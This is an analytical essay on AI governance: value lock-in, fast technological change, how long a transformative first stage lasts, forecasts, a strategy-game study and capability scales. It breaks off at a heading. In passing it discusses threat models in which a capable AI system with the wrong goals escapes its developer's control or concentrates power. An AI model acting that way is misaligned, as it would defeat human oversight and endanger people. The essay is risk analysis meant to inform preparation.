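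In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a "tail risk", an unlikely but very harmful possibility, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He thinks fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed such political and economic risks.

### Making one set of values permanent

A dictatorship that lasts 40 years is terrible, but people can recover from it. The argument about value lock-in is that advanced AI could remove the usual reasons why regimes end. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, contains most of the following steps:

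1. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, new generations have different values, people rebel, foreign powers attack and new technology upsets existing arrangements.
2. Advanced AI could let those in power remove or greatly weaken each of these causes.
3. Some of them will want to, since power helps people protect whatever they value.
4. They could use a short period of secure power to prepare for a longer one.
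5. The values of whoever holds power at that time could therefore last indefinitely.

MacAskill illustrates the second step with a constitution that AI enforces, an idea he takes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A dominant government trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The government makes sure that every military and police robot obeys that system, and stores copies of it in several places. As newer systems learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could bring back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

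He calls the fourth step "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology to make a regime permanent.

History seems to be evidence against lock-in, because nothing of the kind has ever lasted. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. This analogy rebuts the claim that lock-in is impossible, but it doesn't show that history resembles a roulette wheel.

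The economist Robin Hanson makes a stronger objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post responds to an earlier book by MacAskill, which argued that AI could preserve values because software can be copied forever. Hanson points out that cities, companies and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, as does software. To lock in its values, anyone or anything with stable values would also have to take over the world, and Hanson doubts that any AI system will improve suddenly enough to do that. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though a bad regime that lasted a million years would still do great harm.

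Reloading an original copy is a reasonable answer to the point about software. Companies drift partly because nobody can restore the founder's mind from a backup. But storing values doesn't settle how to apply them. An AI system trained in 2040 might have to decide in 2400 whether a new kind of being counts as a citizen, and two faithful copies with different information could disagree.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, concedes that competition between societies may continue to cause change. Technology can remove ageing and famine, but it doesn't obviously stop one government from attacking another. He suggests that such attacks might end if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack. He says he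 is far from confident in this reasoning, but he thinks most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without it.

The argument depends on the scale of the change, because a regime that controls only one country may still lose a war or fall behind its neighbours. Permanence therefore requires either control of nearly everything or a stable division of the world, which makes this the most speculative of the four arguments. It's still worth taking seriously because a mistake could last so long.

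Preventing lock-in could be risky too. MacAskill suggested in his book that humanity might limit competition between values for a while, so that people had time to reflect before doing anything permanent. Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to enforce this could make its own values permanent. Karnofsky says that some kinds of lock-in, such as permanent protection of human rights, could be good.

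### A century of technology in a decade

Technology could also cause a disaster simply by arriving too quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue roughly as follows:

1. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, total research effort will grow far faster than it does now.
2. This will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.
3. New technologies will force governments to make important decisions that are hard to reverse.
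4. People and institutions can't think, negotiate and learn ten times as fast.
5. Governments will therefore make many of these decisions badly unless they prepare in advance.

The first step depends on AI's capacity for research growing quickly. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. In their simple model, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow 600-fold, which means slightly less than doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort.

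To show why speed matters, they imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a deadline of even 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

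The strongest objection to the second step is that research needs experiments as well as thought. People can't finish a ten-year drug trial in one year by thinking harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow some fields, but reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-based research could advance enough to make up for delays elsewhere. AI could also design better experiments and get more from existing data.

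This conflicts with the weak-link models of Jones and Tonetti, in which the slowest tasks hold back the economy. But the argument about risk holds even if only part of the economy speeds up. If AI advances cyberattacks and weapons design by 30 years while medicine and construction advance by three, governments still face 30 years' worth of new weapons. They may be worse off than if everything had advanced together, because they would have fewer new defences and less new wealth to spend on defence.

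Another objection is that governments could let AI handle the consequences, because the other problems hardly matter if superintelligent AI is misaligned, and it can solve them if it is aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before superintelligence does. For example, a group could seize power with AI of intermediate ability, and a later superintelligence might then have to obey that group. Some solutions also work only in advance. Countries may agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner has much less reason to agree afterwards.

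This argument depends on the speed of change. If the same inventions were spread over a century, there would be time for treaties, trials and public debate. AI advisers would help governments keep up, but elected politicians would still have to understand the advice and persuade voters to accept it.

### The benefits of the same stage

The same features could bring enormous benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of new technology to more than double average incomes, and automated factories could raise them much further. Medical research could greatly extend healthy life. They also note that richer societies seem to spend more on safety and to be less likely to go to war. AI could make treaties easier to verify, so countries that distrust each other could still agree not to build certain weapons. Carvalho also thinks a world of great abundance and unprecedented freedom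 is possible.

AI might also reverse the inequalities that colonial rule left behind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't explain how, but one possibility is that AI could make up for a shortage of skilled workers. A country with too few doctors and engineers has to spend decades building universities and training people, many of whom then emigrate. If AI could do much of the work of doctors and engineers cheaply, the country could have good medical advice and engineering within a few years.

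But AI could also worsen these inequalities. Several poor countries have become richer by making goods with cheap labour, which would no longer work if robots were cheaper still. Most of the income would go to the owners of AI and robots, many of whom live in countries that are already rich. Whether AI reduced inequality would therefore depend heavily on who owned it and how governments shared the gains.

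Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also suggest that governments might one day use AI to centrally plan whole economies, and that the results could be very good or very bad.

### Can AI be dangerous before it changes society?

The four arguments differ in how much AI has to change society before the danger arises. The danger may therefore not increase in step with AI's effect on society, so governments may not be able to prepare for the worst risks as the economy changes.

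| Risk | Feature that matters most | Must AI have transformed society first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Capability | No, a few systems could be enough |
| Seizure of power | Replacement of human labour | No, but AI must be able to replace soldiers, police and officials |
| Permanent values | Scale of social change | Not necessarily, but the regime must then reach most of the world |
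| Compressed change | Speed | No, but AI must have sped up research |

Suppose a company has trained a system that is better than any person at research, strategy and persuasion, but hasn't released it. The system has had no effect on wages or growth, but it could still cause a catastrophe if it has the wrong goals and gets out of the company's control. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that a system outperform people at *some* set of tasks that bring power, so a system could meet it without being able to cook a meal or repair a roof.

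Conversely, AI could transform society without the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires. Thousands of specialised machines could drive lorries, harvest crops, build houses and process insurance claims without any of them making long-term plans. They could change society as much as the industrial revolution did and create serious problems for workers, but there would be much less reason to fear that they would seek power.

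Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone can answer that their levels describe potential, so the unreleased system is already radically transformative in the laboratory. On this reading, a system cannot pose the dangers of a level before it reaches that level.

This makes the definition consistent, but someone must already know that the unreleased system could cause a catastrophe before placing it on the top level, so the level can't help anyone discover the danger. The claim that radically transformative AI carries existential risk also becomes partly true by definition, since any AI that could cause an existential catastrophe counts as radically transformative.

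A system's potential to affect society also depends on its circumstances. The same model, with the same abilities, might be fairly safe on an isolated computer with several people watching it, and extremely dangerous if thieves copied it and connected it to the internet. Anyone who classifies systems by their potential therefore has to specify which circumstances they are assuming.

The label "radically transformative" could also cover systems that need different policies. A system that could do every job but never exceeds its instructions would call for changes to taxes, education and ownership, while one that could do few jobs but could help someone start a pandemic would call for strict security. AI developers' danger thresholds address the second system more directly, because they concern what a system could help someone do, not how much it could change the economy.

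It is therefore better to judge separately how much a system could change society if people used it widely and how much harm it could do if someone misused it or lost control of it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels are well suited to the first judgement. The second requires evidence about the system's abilities, its goals and the precautions around it before the system has any visible effect on society.

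## Does the first stage come before the second, and does it give warning?

AI will probably have an effect on society as large as electricity's before it has one as large as the industrial revolution's. But the first change could come anywhere from months to decades before the second, and its value as a warning depends mainly on how long that gap is.

### Four routes to radical change

In their 2019 draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone name four ways in which radically transformative AI could arrive: a radical, rapid, accelerated or incremental shift. They define only the radical shift, in which AI transforms society radically without any smaller AI-driven transformation beforehand to serve as a warning. For example, a secret research team might hit on one new idea and use the resulting system before outsiders knew it existed.

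On the other three routes, transformative AI comes first. Their names suggest different paces. On a natural reading, a rapid shift allows only a year or two of electricity-scale change before radical change begins. An accelerated shift starts slowly and speeds up, perhaps because AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. An incremental shift takes decades, as people adopt one application after another.

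These shifts differ from what Bostrom calls takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Suppose weaker AI gradually transforms work over 20 years, and then a human-level system becomes superintelligent within a month. That would be a very fast takeoff but not a radical shift, because society would have had 20 years of smaller changes to learn from.

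Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought a radical shift was very unlikely. They complained that the AI policy community had still prepared mostly for a sudden arrival and paid little attention to what might come before it.

A radical shift was still possible in late 2026 if the first stage requires society to have actually changed, because a company could automate research while most schools and hospitals were working much as they had in 2020. If the first stage requires only the potential for change on the scale of electricity, AI very probably had that potential by then, so the first stage had already begun and a radical shift was no longer possible.

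### What can two revolutions show?

The case for expecting a first stage is mainly historical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that each production revolution began with a merely transformative technology, such as the domestication of plants in the agricultural revolution and steam power in the industrial revolution. They conclude that inventions of this kind have always come before radical change.

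"Always" here refers to only two cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates the chance that a pattern will continue as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of cases so far and s is the number that fit. With two out of two, the estimate is 3/4, which leaves a 25% chance of an exception, far too high to call "very unlikely". The formula assumes that nobody knows anything else about the subject, so it's only a rough guide, but it shows that the confidence must come mostly from something other than the two cases.

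The bigger problem is that an invention gives warning only once people can see its effects. Steam power did little for British productivity until the industrial revolution was well under way, so its effects came too late to be an early warning. Growing domesticated crops was the agricultural revolution itself, so it's hard to find a smaller transformation that came before it.

Gruetzemacher has since described these technologies differently. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) groups the steam engine and farming with radically transformative AI, as more transformative than electricity. If that is right, neither revolution began with a merely transformative technology, and neither supports the historical argument.

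There are more examples of transformative technologies that were not followed by radical change, and the draft acknowledges that one doesn't always lead to the other. It classes nuclear weapons as transformative, and no production revolution has followed in the 80 years since, though the draft doesn't use them to make this point. It also lists eight general purpose technologies since 1770. Steam, factories and railways belong to the first industrial revolution, but the other five (electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, computers and the internet) did not lead to another change of that size. AI as transformative as electricity would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that radical change was close.

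AI can do some of the work of improving AI, whereas farmers had to improve wheat and engineers had to improve steam engines. This difference could make the time between the stages much shorter than any historical case would suggest.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

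Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and 100% to double in one year.

"Slow" is therefore a relative term. Suppose world output grows by 3%, 10%, 25% and 45% in four successive years, then doubles in the fifth. Output has already doubled over the first four years (1.03 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.45 ≈ 2.05), so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet growth in the first year is ordinary, which leaves about three years' warning before output doubles in a single year. If output had instead grown by 3% in each of the first four years, it would have risen by only 13% before the doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

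Christiano's test doesn't show whether electricity-scale change comes first. Growth of 19% a year is almost at Cotra's threshold for radical change, whereas steam at its peak added less than half a percentage point. If AI added half a point to growth for 30 years and output then suddenly doubled in one, society would have had a long first stage, but Christiano would call the takeoff fast. Conversely, if growth jumped from 3% to 19% overnight, stayed there for four years and then jumped to 100%, the takeoff would count as slow even though there had been no electricity-scale stage.

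AI could also become dangerous before world output doubles. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He argued that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. World output could still be growing at its usual 3% when such a system appeared.

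### Forecasts of a short first stage

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects one of the shortest gaps between the two stages. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that forecasts radical change. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution did. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later.

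The group's forecasts have moved in both directions since then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

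Less than three months later, the forecasts had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029.

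The main reason was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR used an index that combines Anthropic's results on many tests into one score. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had risen by about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. At that pace, a year's worth of progress takes about seven months.

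Lifland and colleagues then extended this and other trends, and most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027, but it was later when they also required the May speed-up to be only 1.2-fold.

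This evidence is serious but fragile. METR's margin of error for the 1.9 figure ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% figure was presented as a guess. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. Much of the data also comes from one company over about a year, so the extrapolations support one another less than they seem to.

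The episode is also an example of what a warning might look like. Before METR's report, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. A measurement from inside a company surprised people who studied the question full-time, while productivity statistics showed no sign of the speedup.

### Reasons to expect a longer one

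Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are dates for different events, so the 13-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. Full automation includes work such as plumbing and nursing, while a superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research. The 20% and 50% figures are a fairer comparison because they concern the same event, and the two men agreed that the difference between them wasn't huge. Erdil also expected rapid progress in the coming year, including AI that could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that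 fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that better AI methods affect society only after companies have turned them into useful products and people have reorganised their work around those products. The last step is usually the slowest. A hospital may get access to an excellent diagnostic system in a day, but it still has to test the system, train its doctors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades.

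Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't imply a minor effect. In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms, they expect transformative AI and doubt that radically transformative AI will follow quickly, if at all. The ordinary productivity figures of 2026 fit this view well. METR's finding is harder to fit, because an AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators. It is unclear how far such a company could get before it needed outsiders, for example to build chip factories or run clinical trials.

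The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could keep accelerating even inside a laboratory. The idea he criticises depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner. If AI took 12 months to double its ability, then six months, then three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, it would be 1,024 times as capable after ten doublings, in just under two years. Mathematically, its ability would become infinite at two years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

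If each doubling took 12 months, AI would be only four times as capable after two years. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect improvement to slow down rather than speed up: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and growth eventually runs into physical limits. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do. These arguments are stronger against growth that continues without limit than against a burst that fades after two or three years, but such a burst could still last long enough to make AI radically transformative.

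### One step or a series of changes?

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), is about these uncertainties. It covers how AI might develop after it roughly matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Its bar for superintelligence is much higher than Bostrom's. A superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

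They describe four pathways between the two, which could operate at once:

- Developers keep scaling up computing power, models and data.
- Researchers discover a new approach that replaces today's methods or greatly improves them.
- Large numbers of AI agents work together as a company or a market does, and the group becomes far more capable than any member.
- AI improves AI, either by designing better systems, by producing data and tools that later systems learn from, or by dividing up work more efficiently.

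Progress along the scaling pathway is the easiest to forecast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which the researchers round down to tenfold. If this continued for a decade, developers would have the equivalent of 10 billion times as much computing power.

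Even if the best systems stopped improving, existing abilities would become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall fourfold each year. A task that costs $1 billion would then cost about $250,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", because companies could buy routine mental work as cheaply and easily as they buy electricity. This would probably be enough for transformative AI without any progress towards superintelligence, so the first stage could arrive in full even if the second never did.

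The report also considers seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, along with what might offset each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Developers run out of good material for training | Simulations and data generated by AI |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
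| Limits of current methods | Neural networks can't reach human-level AI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Human concepts | AI trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning directly from the physical world, or groups of AI agents |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score abilities beyond the human level | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
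| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each friction as an open question, but they give reasons to think the growing difficulty of research may matter less than Thorstad suggests. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI could do the research, and computing power in their adjusted sense grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. The extra AI researchers would help with the thinking but not with the experiments.

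The friction over human concepts is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues think a modern language model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity if it were trained on as much text as now, but all of that text reflected what people knew before Newton. If AI needs to form new concepts by testing them against the world, the speed of experiments might limit progress towards superintelligence. Even then, they think large groups of AI agents might reach it together.

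They conclude that AI might cause a series of transformative changes, as it produces breakthroughs in one field after another, rather than the single dramatic step people usually picture when they think of AGI. If so, the boundary between the two stages could be hard to see. For example, cheap mental work might transform offices in one decade and new materials might transform manufacturing in the next, with no obvious end to the electricity-scale stage.

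These authors disagree more about how long the first stage will last than about whether there will be one. Their positions match Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's routes only approximately, since none of them uses the pair's terms for the shifts.

| Position | Main expectation | Closest route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a substantial slowdown | Rapid |
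| Erdil | 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, full automation around 2040 | Accelerated |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects spread over decades | Incremental, if radical change comes at all |
| Thorstad | Self-improvement is unlikely to keep accelerating | Incremental, if radical change comes at all |
| Genewein and colleagues | Great uncertainty, perhaps a series of changes | Accelerated or incremental |

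### What happened in 43 games

Role-play is another way to think about the first stage. In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments of the United States and China and large technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

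Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In the games, AI advances through a four-level "technology tree". The last level is radically transformative AI, which can be either a single system that pursues its own goals or a large collection of AI services. The facilitators relied mostly on memory. They had filled in a form about what happened for only 17 of the 43 games, and had written reports for clients after about a quarter of the 43.

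They recall that AI usually destabilised the world well before it reached the last level. Global stability, which the game scores out of 10, started at 7 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The causes included unaddressed harms from new AI products and hostile acts between the United States and China.

In the games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on it near the end. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. Sometimes the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the system.

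The first stage gave plenty of warning, but the players often failed to use it. Government policy was usually slow and reactive. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes moved on to other issues in later turns. AI decided an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

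Often, several teams reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner. But because a turn lasts two years, one team could have reached it considerably earlier than the others.

These results don't give the probability of real events. If the losing side had attacked in 20 of the 43 games, the 47% rate would describe play under a particular set of rules, run by particular people, and not the chance of war over AI. With different rules for how cyberattacks succeed, the figure might have been 10% or 80%.

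Some of the findings are also close to the game's assumptions. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly so that players would take the possibility seriously. They also designed the game so that companies would get ahead and cause problems unless governments acted in advance, so it isn't surprising that governments fell behind. The technology tree puts radically transformative AI after three lower levels, so the game isn't evidence of whether a radical shift is likely.

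The same three people helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions, chose which patterns to report and co-wrote the study. They regularly discussed their games with one another, so their recollections don't count as three independent reports. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that the players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, and that many already worked on AI or were training to do so. Such players may make different decisions from the Chinese leadership, or from a president who has thought little about AI.

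The players' refusal to wait is perhaps the most interesting result, because the rules didn't require it and many of them cared about AI safety. But people take risks on the last turn of a game that they might not take if real lives were at stake. The study is most useful for finding problems that a plan should be able to survive, such as a stolen model or a treaty that one side secretly breaks. For example, officials drafting an agreement to slow down could plan for a rival defecting, since the few such agreements in the games often failed that way.

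### What would each route mean for early policy?

Changes in society would give no warning of a radical shift, so any useful warning would have to come from inside the laboratory. Policies that depend on public alarm would come too late, so governments would need the right to inspect advanced systems, and companies would need good security, before anyone could point to serious harm.

A rapid shift would give some warning, but perhaps not enough to prepare a response from scratch. If a law takes two years to pass and the first stage lasts 18 months, a law proposed when that stage begins would pass after it ends. One option is to agree in advance on how to respond to a specific signal. For instance, a law could require a pause for safety tests once independent evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research. METR's investigation alone took 11 weeks, so measuring the signal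 would use up some of the available time.

An accelerated shift could mislead people the most because its early stages would look manageable. If AI's effect on the economy doubled every year for eight years, it would have reached only a sixteenth of its final size after four years. There would be early warnings, but they would be easy to dismiss, and by the time they were obvious, most of the opportunity to prepare would be gone. Regulators could still use the first stage to learn which rules work before the largest changes arrived.

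An incremental shift would give the most warning and the strongest case for waiting to regulate. Governments could watch how AI affected jobs or policing and correct mistakes, whereas rules written too early might address the wrong problems or keep useful products off the market. But some early choices would still be hard to reverse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard layout, patented in 1878, which people still use although many consider it inferior. A surveillance system or a dependence on one AI supplier could last in the same way.

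Nobody in 2026 could know which route AI would take, so the best early policies were those worth having on several routes. Better security against the theft of AI models, for example, would be vital in a rapid shift and still useful in an incremental one. Christiano wanted companies to go further and pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets, which would be a much greater sacrifice if the danger turned out to be decades away.

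A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 also justifies considerable preparation. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo gave different odds but agreed that a workable plan was needed. Such a plan would need someone to notice when the odds changed, and the most important evidence of 2026 came from internal data and staff interviews at a single company. Outsiders can't rely on such warning unless they have regular access to all the leading developers.

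## How do scales of AI capability compare with levels of impact?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels describe how much AI changes society, while most other well-known scales describe what AI systems can do. A system can rank high on one kind and low on the other, so policymakers need to know which kind they are using.

Matthijs Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI in LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review from a think tank on law and AI. He sorted them into four families:

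- *Form.* These definitions describe the finished system, as "AGI" and "human-level AI" do.
- *Pathway.* These describe how researchers might build it. Maas lists at least 11 proposed routes, such as scaling up current methods or emulating a human brain.
- *Effect on society.* These describe what AI changes, whatever its design. Transformative AI and radically transformative AI belong here.
- *Critical capabilities.* These pick out abilities that could have extreme effects in a particular field, such as doing AI research without human help.

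Some terms belong to more than one family. AGI usually describes a form of AI, but Maas also found a definition based on economic competitiveness, which he grouped with definitions based on AI's effects on society.

Maas argues that the best family depends on the purpose. Engineers need to know what they are building, so form and pathway matter most to them. Regulators care more about harm, and a system can do a lot of harm without being fully general. Maas also warns that people tend to imagine "real AGI" as always just around the corner, never already in use. He still sees value in terms like AGI, partly because AI companies say they are trying to build it and the public should be able to debate that goal.

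### Levels of AGI

The most detailed capability scale comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) wanted something like the levels of automation for self-driving cars, so that people could compare systems and discuss their risks in common terms. They rate what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person. They leave out physical skills but consider the ability to learn new tasks essential.

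The scale has two dimensions. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do that well. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of mental work.

| Performance level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work |
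| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

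From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In 2023, the best language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other tasks at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI.

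Morris and colleagues did not provide a test for their levels, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since no person can do everything either. Showing that a system hasn't reached a level is easier, because a tester only needs to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

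The scale also has only two degrees of generality, so a chess program and a system that does a third of all office work could both be "narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, includes their criticism that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing.

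*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises Google DeepMind's scale for making generality explicit but notes that it has no formal procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. This leaves the company with a lot of discretion over a scale it might use to rate its own products.

### How much people let AI do

Morris and colleagues argue that risk also depends on how people use a system, so they added a separate scale of autonomy, with examples of the risks each level introduces.

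| Autonomy level | Who does what | Risks listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None from AI |
| 1: Tool | A person stays in full control and AI does routine parts | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
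| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Mass job loss, widespread ennui, a declining belief that humans are special |
| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Better AI makes higher levels of autonomy practical, but nobody has to use them. A learner driver may still need a car with no automation even when perfect self-driving cars exist. A hospital could use the same model as a consultant that answers doctors' questions or as an agent that changes prescriptions without asking. The model's mistakes would be much more dangerous in the second role, even though its ability would be the same.

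Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous assistants to require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, which now looks too cautious. No person could have supervised every step taken by the thousands of AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Companies can evidently give AI a lot of autonomy on some tasks before it is excellent at most tasks.

### Ratings since 2023

The 2023 ratings are out of date, but later ones are hard to find. Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* reports that the 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* still rated AI as only Emerging. Todd agreed that it was not yet Competent. He thought the best systems were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days and at learning from experience over longer periods.

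Progress later that year probably made some of this out of date. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Google DeepMind still described AGI as close in September 2026, which implies that it had not arrived. The best systems of late 2026 were probably above the Emerging level, given what they could do in mathematics and programming. But those two fields don't cover most cognitive tasks, and nobody can settle the question without an agreed list of tasks.

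### OpenAI's five levels

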